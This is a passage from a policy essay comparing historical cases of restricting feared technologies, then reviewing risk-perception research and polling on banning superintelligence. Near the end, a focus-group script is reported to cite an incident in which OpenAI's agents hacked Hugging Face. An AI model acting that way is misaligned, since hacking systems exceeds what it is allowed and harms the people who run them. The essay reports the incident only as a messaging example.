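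The feared mechanism was specific, but parts of it were uncertain. Biologists knew that *E. coli* lives in people and that bacteria swap genes, but they didn't know whether a laboratory strain would survive outside the lab or whether the new genes would do any harm if it did. Some of the other worries were vaguer. Peterson lists eleven hazards that scientists were discussing, including the possibility that any gene might be harmful in a new setting.

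No law required the pause in recombinant DNA experiments, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed it, including the many scientists who disliked it. In Britain, the Medical Research Council more or less banned the experiments. Recombinant DNA had hurt nobody, but the British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

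In February 1975, 153 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Some were reluctant to call any experiment dangerous, in case the pause became permanent. Others expected governments to ban the research if scientists seemed careless. According to Peterson, the debate changed direction when someone suggested ranking experiments by estimated risk and matching the precautions to the rank. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers and treated exhaust air. The participants also agreed to keep deferring a few kinds of work, such as copying the genes for toxins.

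The statement gives ignorance as the reason for caution, and one of its main remedies did not require knowing what the harm would be. The biologist Sydney Brenner had proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. If they worked, they would protect people from either a new toxin or a new tumour virus, and researchers could test them by checking that the bacteria died.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. In a foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, the ethicist LeRoy Walters explains that scientists complied because they could otherwise lose their federal funding. One scientist had his grants cut after he tried the technique on two patients without permission in 1980. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, though several submitted their plans anyway. The NIH had relaxed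 most of the rules by about 1982, and Walters estimates that they delayed research by two or three years at most.

The feared epidemics never came. Berg reports hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. There is little reason to credit the precautions, since no hazard was documented after the NIH relaxed them either. Fredrickson adds that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because they restricted some of the experiments that would have measured them. Walters still thinks the caution was prudent given what people knew in 1975, which seems right for a delay of that length.

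### The ozone layer

The ozone case began in the same year as Berg's letter, but scientists could explain much more fully how the harm would occur. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because these gases hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that the gases would therefore last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and is then free to destroy another. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites a 1971 estimate that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

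Nobody had yet observed this damage. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators the hypothesis was "purely speculative", and some officials agreed that it was too early to act. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology, records that in July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) turned down environmental lawyers for lack of evidence. The CPSC later granted a petition from the same group. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the hypothesis but advised the government to wait before regulating. Two other agencies proposed a phase-out the next month.

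The resulting ban on most CFC spray cans took effect in stages from October 1978. It was ordinary binding law, and according to the Federal Register (1993), it ended nearly half of American CFC consumption. It also cost little, since consumers had already cut their aerosol purchases by more than half. Sunstein attributes that drop partly to how easily people could imagine skin cancer and partly to how little they needed spray cans. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) told shoppers that they might not notice any difference, since many brands had already switched to other gases or to pumps. The agencies left refrigerators and air conditioners for a later decision.

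European governments had the same science and did much less. Sunstein reports that they thought the evidence too speculative to justify the cost, and that their publics were fairly indifferent. He also reports that Britain earned a good deal from exporting CFCs and that its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a major producer. American enthusiasm had faded by 1982, when members of the US delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

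British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Sources disagree about how much the discovery contributed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that followed in September 1987. Sunstein thinks it transformed the politics of the talks. But Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might not be man-made, and that available measurements showed no increase in ultraviolet light at ground level. Both accounts could be true if the hole alarmed the public while scientists were still unsure of its cause. Either way, the negotiators had evidence that the atmosphere had been damaged but no evidence that anyone had been hurt.

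The costs had also changed by then. DuPont had made progress on substitutes and publicly backed international limits in 1986. Inside the Reagan administration, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes documents suggesting that the council swayed the cabinet more than earlier accounts had recognised. In the treaty, the United States and 22 other countries promised to halve certain CFCs from their 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* finds that American compliance costs were close to the official estimates and that economic disruption was limited.

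### Blinding lasers and human cloning

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could blind enemy soldiers. Accidents with ordinary military rangefinders had already shown how the injury happens. The eye focuses the laser beam onto the retina, and the beam burns it. From 1989 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought experts together to describe the injuries and argue for a ban. A Chinese manufacturer began offering such a weapon for sale in 1995, and in October of that year governments adopted a protocol, in force since 1998, that bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and their transfer to anyone.

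The protocol on blinding laser weapons binds the states that have joined it but requires little of them. Armies may keep lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. They also had many other ways to disable enemy soldiers. Trager makes a similar point about chemical and biological weapons, which he thinks were easier to ban because some powerful countries considered them less effective than the alternatives. Such agreements can be fragile. In 1899 governments at The Hague prohibited shells designed to spread poison gas, which no army had yet used on a large scale. Armies fighting in the First World War began using gas on that scale in 1915.

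Human cloning became a realistic prospect in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Anyone who tried the same thing with people could expect miscarriages and deformed babies, so it was possible to explain how cloning would cause physical harm before anyone had cloned a person. Many people also objected for reasons other than safety. They feared that a clone would lack her own identity or that parents would come to order children like goods, and often they simply found the idea repugnant.

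Lawmakers moved quickly to ban reproductive cloning. The Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman. These bans prevented almost nothing useful, since hardly anyone had a serious reason to clone a baby. Banning cloned embryos for medical research was more contentious, because scientists hoped to obtain stem cells from them. The US House of Representatives voted twice to ban both kinds of cloning, but the Senate never agreed, and the United States still has no federal ban on either. The United Nations abandoned a proposed treaty over the same disagreement and adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005 instead.

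### Moon microbes and mirror bacteria

The quarantine of the Apollo astronauts comes closest to a restriction based on an unspecified danger. In the 1960s most scientists doubted that anything lived on the Moon, but they could not rule out an organism that might infect people, livestock or crops. No one could say what the organism would be, how it would spread or what disease it would cause.

A committee of American health, agriculture and other officials required precautions against disease from the Moon. The crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 spent about three weeks in isolation, while technicians in Houston exposed mice, quail, shrimp, cockroaches and plants to lunar dust to see whether they fell ill. NASA also gave itself the legal power to detain anyone who had come into contact with lunar material. It dropped the quarantine before Apollo 15 because nothing had fallen ill.

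People who feared a lunar microbe could not describe it in detail, but they based their precautions on ordinary medicine. Doctors knew that infections incubate, that an infected animal usually shows signs, and that isolation stops many diseases. The measures were also cheap next to the cost of a Moon landing, and NASA compromised when stricter ones would have been expensive. Strict containment would have meant keeping the Apollo 11 crew sealed in the capsule until it was aboard a ship. Instead, a diver opened the hatch at sea to hand in isolation suits, which let cabin air out over the Pacific. If the Moon had harboured a dangerous microbe, it might well have escaped then.

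Mirror bacteria are the newest case. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror germ. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria probably could not attack it either, and it could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists feared that it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could recall it once it was loose.

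No one has made a whole mirror cell, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. But laboratories had already tested parts of the argument, showing, for example, that mirror-image proteins resist digestion and provoke only weak antibody responses. Mirror life is therefore an unusually good example of an unprecedented catastrophe with a specified mechanism. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

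At follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, participants discussed how close to creating a living mirror cell researchers should get before stopping. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could help make long-lasting drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. In 2026 the restraint still seems to rest mainly on voluntary promises by scientists and funders, with no national law written specifically against mirror bacteria. Little would be lost by giving up the bacterium, since no industry depends on it. Scientists disagree about the precursors, which may be more valuable.

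### Nanotechnology and particle colliders

Other fears have been widely publicized but have led to very few laws. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves using the material around them. If they escaped control, they might consume every living thing, an outcome people came to call "grey goo". The catastrophe was specific, and there was a rough account of how it could happen, but nobody could check the steps because nobody knew how to build the machines.

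In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone would be able to build the self-replicating machines people feared in the foreseeable future. It put more emphasis on a smaller hazard that regulators could test, which was that nanoparticles might be toxic if inhaled. Most of the later law deals with nanoparticles. Since 2013, for example, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to list nano-sized ingredients on the label.

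The fear about particle colliders was more precise. Before the Large Hadron Collider started near Geneva in 2008, critics suggested that it might produce a microscopic black hole that, instead of evaporating, would sink into the Earth and slowly consume it. Two of them asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the project, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Physicists took the claim seriously and answered that cosmic rays, often with more energy than the collider can reach, have been striking the Earth and much denser stars for billions of years without destroying them.

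Describing a mechanism in detail therefore does not guarantee regulation, since experts can then examine the claim and may find it wrong. Many advocates of restricting AI hope that a more detailed account of the catastrophe would persuade sceptics. It might, but it would also give them a specific claim to refute.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union adopted some of its strictest technology rules in response to a mostly vague fear of genetically modified food. American shipments of modified soya and maize began to arrive in 1996, when Europeans had just learned that beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease could kill people. Officials had said the beef was safe, and many Europeans didn't trust them when they said the same about modified food. Scientists raised a few specific concerns, such as new allergens, harm to insects and genes spreading to wild plants. But much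 of the public opposition came from a feeling that scientists were meddling with food and could not know what would happen.

From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. It then required companies to trace and label modified ingredients, and in 2015 it let member states ban cultivation for reasons unconnected with safety, such as land use or farming policy. More than half banned it in at least part of their territory. Farmers in the EU commercially grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is in Spain, but the EU imports large quantities of modified soya for livestock feed.

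So a fear near the fourth level can produce binding and lasting law. Requiring tests before approving modified crops was reasonable in the 1990s, when the crops were new and could spread their genes. The long resistance since then is harder to defend. A large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was riskier to eat than other food. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that adopting the crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent and cut pesticide use by 37 percent. The results varied widely, and the critics were right about some things, since weeds resistant to the herbicides used with these crops have become a serious problem in the United States. Even so, Europe seems to have given up real benefits for protection from a danger that mostly didn't exist.

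Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops also harmed people outside Europe. In 2002, Zambia refused genetically modified American maize during a food shortage, partly because its government worried about losing exports to European buyers.

The NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years as evidence came in. Europe was slower to relax its rules on modified crops, though the technology is largely the same. Negotiators agreed only in December 2025 to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the restrictions. The American rules governed scientists who wanted to do the research and kept producing data, while the European rules pleased voters who saw no benefit in the crops and had no reason to revisit the question. Patients can see the benefit of medicines such as insulin, and Berg points out that countries which keep modified plants out of their food don't object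 to medicines made with the same methods.

### Mechanism, cost and the number of actors

The table places each fear at the most specific level its proponents could support at the time of the main decision. These are rough judgements, since most campaigns involved several fears.

| Case | Level of the fear | Rule | Cost to those bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Specified mechanism, with gaps | Voluntary pause, then a condition of funding | Two or three years' delay at most |
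| CFC spray cans, 1978 | Specified mechanism | Binding US law | Low |
| CFCs, 1987 | Specified mechanism, with observed ozone loss | Binding treaty | Moderate, with substitutes in sight |
| Blinding lasers | Specified mechanism | Binding treaty | Low |
| Apollo crews | Named outcome, with an unknown organism | Binding quarantine | Low |
| Cloned babies | Specified mechanism, plus moral objections | Binding in many countries | Very low |
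| Mirror bacteria | Specified mechanism | Voluntary | Low so far |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Named outcome | Almost none | None |
| Collider black holes | Specified mechanism, which physicists refuted | None | None |
| Modified crops in Europe | Mostly unspecified danger | Binding law | High for some farmers and seed companies |

In most of the cases that led to restrictions, someone could describe how the harm might plausibly occur, but nobody had yet been harmed. This refutes the sceptic's strong claim that law has to wait for victims, but supports the milder claim that law usually needs an account of how the harm would occur. No case here rests on an unspecified danger alone. The Apollo quarantine relied on general knowledge of infection, and opponents of modified crops could cite at least a few specific hazards. People who want to restrict superintelligence have no equally well-understood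 class of dangers to cite.

But the table also suggests a simpler explanation, that people accept restrictions on things they don't much want. Some comparisons within the cases help separate the two explanations, because the value of the technology changed while the science stayed roughly the same. American regulators banned CFCs in spray cans but allowed them in refrigerators. Britain, which exported CFCs, resisted controls that the United States had already adopted. Many countries banned cloning babies while continuing to argue about cloning embryos for research. In each comparison, the stricter rule fell on the use people could more easily do without. None is a perfect experiment, since the American public was also more alarmed about ozone than the British public, and cloning a baby raises moral questions that cloning cells may not.

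European crop rules look like an exception because modified seeds were worth a great deal of money. But most of the companies that stood to profit were American, and European shoppers could buy other food at about the same price. A technology's value may matter less than whether the people who benefit from it can influence the legislature.

The number of actors probably matters as well. Only five companies made bulk CFCs in the United States, one agency ran the Apollo programme, and two federal agencies paid for most of the early recombinant DNA research. A small group is easier to persuade and monitor. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that this favours controls on AI, since one or a few companies dominate several stages of the advanced chip supply chain. Having few actors is not enough by itself, because a single laboratory ran the collider and no government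 stopped it.

Timing may also have helped at Asilomar. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech was founded to commercialize it in 1976. Berg says scientists settled the matter before lasting opposition could form, and he doubts a similar meeting would work for technologies people already have an economic interest in. Superintelligence would be a hard case by this standard, since the companies pursuing it are already among the most valuable in the world.

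### What nine chosen cases cannot show

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence often point to technologies that are already regulated. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that humanity is "pretty good" at slowing technology down, citing medicines, nuclear power, housing and even hairdressing. These examples are good evidence that governments can restrict profitable activities, but not that they will do so before anyone is hurt. American drug law, for instance, grew stricter in 1938 after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, and again in 1962 after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects.

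The nine cases above have a similar weakness. They are included because historians and campaigners remember them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a vague fear leads to law. That would require a list of all the technologies people have feared, including those whose critics gave up and left no record. AI Impacts concedes that most technologies never face a ban or crippling regulation, but adds that most are also less frightening than AI.

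Nine cases are also too few to show which explanation mattered more, because nearly every restricted technology had a plausible mechanism for harm and little was lost by restricting it. Hindsight may also make the fears look more precise than they were. Once people take a danger seriously, scientists study it and describe it better, and later accounts tend to credit the original warning with that precision. Some of the eleven hazards on Peterson's list would look quite vague if the list did not also include a plausible scenario involving *E. coli*.

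The cases also include no technology with the commercial and military value that governments and companies expect from superintelligence. CFCs were worth billions of dollars a year, but nobody thought that the first country to give them up would lose power relative to other countries.

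## How people respond to a danger they cannot picture

In most of the cases where governments acted before anyone was hurt, somebody could explain how the harm would happen. One possible reason is that people struggle to fear what they cannot picture, and politicians rarely act on something voters don't fear. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how vividness and unfamiliarity affect fear, mostly using ordinary hazards, and only some of their findings support this idea.

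### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study of 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters or their spouses. They rated thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on questions such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them with two dimensions. One, called dread, is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The other, usually called unknown risk, is high when a hazard seems new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood.

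Nuclear power scored very high on both. In a related study using the same thirty hazards, League members ranked it the riskiest, while fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The professionals' rankings roughly followed the number of deaths each hazard causes per year, while the public's followed dread much more closely. Slovic reported in *Science* in 1987 that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

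Superintelligence would presumably score near the top on both dimensions, so the lack of an explanation could add to the fear. Slovic also argued that people treat accidents as signals. A train crash can kill many passengers yet cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that something much worse is coming.

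But dread predicted people's attitudes better than unfamiliarity did, and an unfamiliar hazard can still be easy to picture. Few of the people in Oregon could have explained how a reactor fails, but they had all seen photographs of Hiroshima. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that Slovic's correlations look strong partly because they use average ratings. When he analysed individuals' answers, the same dimensions explained only about a fifth of the differences in how risky people rated a hazard.

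### Why a named cause seems more likely

Experiments on insurance suggest that people respond more to a danger when they know its cause. In a 1993 study, Eric Johnson and three colleagues asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on an imagined flight. One group would pay an average of $14.12 for cover against death from any act of terrorism. A second group would pay only $12.03 for cover against death for any reason, which includes terrorism. A third would pay $10.31 for cover against death from mechanical failure.

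The first two figures differ by only about two dollars, which may be partly due to chance. But the offers for terrorism coverage and mechanical failure coverage add up to more than $24, twice what people would pay for a policy that covered both and everything else. The word "terrorism" probably made people think of bombs and hijackers, while "any reason" gave them nothing to picture.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, rather than of the event itself, and that the judgement depends on how much evidence the description brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for hypothesis A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, then the judged probability of A is

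P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose A consists of two more specific possibilities, A1 and A2, that can't both happen. In ordinary probability theory, the chance of A is the sum of their chances. In support theory, the support for A, s(A), can be smaller than s(A1) + s(A2), because someone who hears only the general description may not think of every case it includes.

Tversky and Koehler found that Stanford students gave higher estimates for a category of death when its causes were listed separately. The students were asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a given cause. Those who judged natural causes as a single category put the chance at 58 percent on average, while those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73 percent. The true figure was about 92 percent, so listing the causes made the estimates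 more accurate. For unnatural causes, it made them less accurate, raising them from 32 percent to 53 percent when the true figure was about 8 percent.

Examples make a danger seem more likely only if they seem typical. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease in general, presumably because the list drew their attention to less common causes. This suggests that an account of AI catastrophe that involves a hacked warning system might make catastrophe seem more likely, while one that involves removing oxygen from the atmosphere might make it seem less likely. The scenario a sceptic asks for can change his estimate without giving him new evidence.

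### Reading about a danger and living through it

The psychologist Elke Weber argued in 2006 that global warming doesn't scare people much because most of them know it from graphs and forecasts. She thought worry comes mainly from experience and the associations it leaves, and that statistics about a distant danger cause little worry even in people who accept them. In a British survey of 1,822 people published in 2011, those who had experienced flooding were somewhat more concerned about climate change than those who hadn't, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

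Some people who worry about superintelligence say they also struggle to picture the danger. The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* compares the usual arguments to an odourless gas. Suppliers add a smell to household gas so that people will notice a leak, and the writer wants an argument that would make the risk as noticeable. He finds the anger and sadness of people who fear losing their jobs to AI much easier to understand than the flat way experts recite their probabilities of extinction.

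Experience can also make people less afraid. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig, Weber and two colleagues, students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. When they read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss. Among students who had to learn the odds by sampling each option as often as they liked, only 28 percent did. Many of them had seen the large loss rarely or not at all when they stopped sampling. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots without disaster, and that experience may reassure them more than a written warning alarms them.

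These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different things. Slovic's participants compared hazards and said how strictly they wanted each one regulated. Tversky and Koehler's participants estimated probabilities, and Weber wrote about the kind of worry that gets people to act. Someone might want strict rules for superintelligence because it sounds uncontrollable, think a catastrophe fairly unlikely because he can't imagine how it would happen, and rarely worry about it.

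### Whether fear leads to action

Public health researchers have tested frightening messages for about seventy years, mostly on subjects such as smoking and disease. An influential theory by Kim Witte, published in 1992, holds that people who hear of a threat also consider whether they can do anything about it. They try to reduce the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

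The largest review of these experiments only partly supports the theory. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 papers, covering about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The effect was about twice as large when the message also described something effective that people could do. But messages without such advice still worked to some extent, and the reviewers found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired. Messages also worked better for encouraging a single action, such as getting screened for a disease, than for encouraging a change of habit.

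Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a stricter conclusion in 2013, using only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy and that recorded what people did. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people were confident they could do something effective. This evidence is more relevant to the question, but there is much less of it. Fear probably works better when it comes with a remedy, but it is less certain that it fails without one.

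Someone who fears lung cancer can stop smoking, but nobody can protect themselves from superintelligence in a similar way. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who brought up the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A campaigner could offer him a law to support, but he would have to believe that legislators would pass it and companies would obey it. Campaigners who say that a superintelligence would be impossible to control may have particular trouble, because they also have to persuade people that its development can still be stopped.

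### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who are themselves worried about extinction, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns should start with harms to jobs and children, because years of prominent warnings have failed to mobilise the public. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about events unlike anything in their own lives.

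Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these processes in the case of AI. Their claim about death rests on terror management theory, whose best-known effect did not appear in a large multi-laboratory replication published in 2022. The claim also does not fit their own examples well, since the AI stories that attracted the most public interest were about teenagers who had killed themselves.

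An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Messages about jobs ranked first, with those about children close behind. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

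This is decent evidence that extinction messages are less persuasive than messages about jobs, at least when people see them side by side. Extinction messages may still work, since the method only ranks messages against each other, and a message could come last even if it persuaded nearly everyone who read it. Nobody in the study saw an extinction message alone, and nobody had to sign anything or contact anyone. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible arguments about extinction. A single poorly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which shows how much the results depend on wording.

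The paper also uses Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Trippenbach and colleagues call this evidence illustrative, which is right because people search for a news story for many reasons. Still, it suggests that the death of an identifiable person made some people curious about regulation and that statements by scientists mostly didn't.

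Even if they are right about persuasion, a campaign about jobs and children may not produce rules that help with superintelligence. They hope that public pressure over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing, audits and liability, which would also help against larger dangers. But they admit it might lead only to age limits for chatbots. The test ban treaty is a discouraging precedent because it did not limit the weapons themselves.

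### Experiments with AI warnings

Critics of extinction warnings also have the opposite worry, that the warnings work too well and distract people from harms AI is already causing. Weber had similarly suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one danger would leave less for others.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated statements about what AI could do, how likely each outcome was, and how much it would matter.

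Reading headlines about existential risks made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence on whether the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was mixed, but mostly suggested they did not. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, they lowered people's ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, which was borderline significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. That decline did not recur in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

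Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least for the next few minutes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that this leaves open whether such warnings affect funding, expertise or the attention of regulators. People answering a survey can rate both kinds of harm as serious, but ministers have limited time, so a government could neglect present harms even if its voters cared about both.

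Longer texts seem to have larger effects, though the studies are weaker. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and asked for their views before and after. Readers came to see AI's effect on society much less favourably and lost some confidence in safety testing. The result for losing control of AI, the outcome closest to the usual fear of superintelligence, was inconclusive. The questions on testing and control differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the measured change or the lack of it.

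Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. The explanation used an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it, but cannot reliably tell which applicants are honest. The analogy conveys the disadvantage of dealing with something cleverer than oneself without describing a disaster. Afterwards, 52 percent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56 percent said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read an argument may guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and asking them how much they have changed encourages them to report a change.

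A public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also seems to have changed minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a survey that 89 people completed both before and after it. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and a fifth lowered them. The attendees were not typical of the public, as their starting estimate of 50 percent shows. Newcomers and experts may have responded differently because the arguments mainly persuade people who have not heard the counterarguments, or because experts had already taken the arguments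 into account.

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Participants no longer dismissed future catastrophe as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

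Slovic's idea of accidents as signals would predict this. The hack killed nobody, but it gave people an event to picture, and they took it as evidence of what more capable systems might do. The comparison with July is not a clean test, because Engagious used different people in August and changed other parts of the script, including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The July participants had also supported six specific policies, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The story of the hack may therefore have made the fear more believable, but people may not have needed it to support the policies.

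### Agreement in the polls

Most Americans favored restraining the development of superintelligence in polls from 2023 and 2025. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 63 percent said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives its margin of error as 2.2 points. The institute announced that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should either not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable or never be developed at all.

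The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI depends on the alternatives offered. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June 2026, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. But when choosing between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, voters preferred standards by 66 percent to 21. They preferred the same ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17.

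These answers are consistent if voters care about keeping control and don't much mind how the government achieves it. The standards on offer included guardrails to keep AI from evading human control, so someone who chose them could reasonably think they offered the same protection as a ban, with fewer drawbacks. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree mainly about whether any standard could guarantee that protection against a superintelligence, but the question was worded as if one could. The 82 percent figure also comes from an agree-or-disagree question that mentions no drawbacks, and such questions tend to produce high agreement.

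News organisations have usually polled people about AI in general. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. These results show a wish for caution, but someone thinking only about their job could give all of these answers.

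Polls about AI and human extinction have results that differ by nearly a factor of two. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether various consequences of AI were a high risk. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent called human extinction a high risk, compared with 73 percent for the hacking of secure computer systems and 65 percent for the loss of many jobs. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that 60 to 65 percent of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. The polling group Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed more than 3,000 people for that result. The states and samples differ, but most of the gap probably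 comes from the wording, because agreeing that AI could eventually pose a risk is a weaker claim than calling the risk high.

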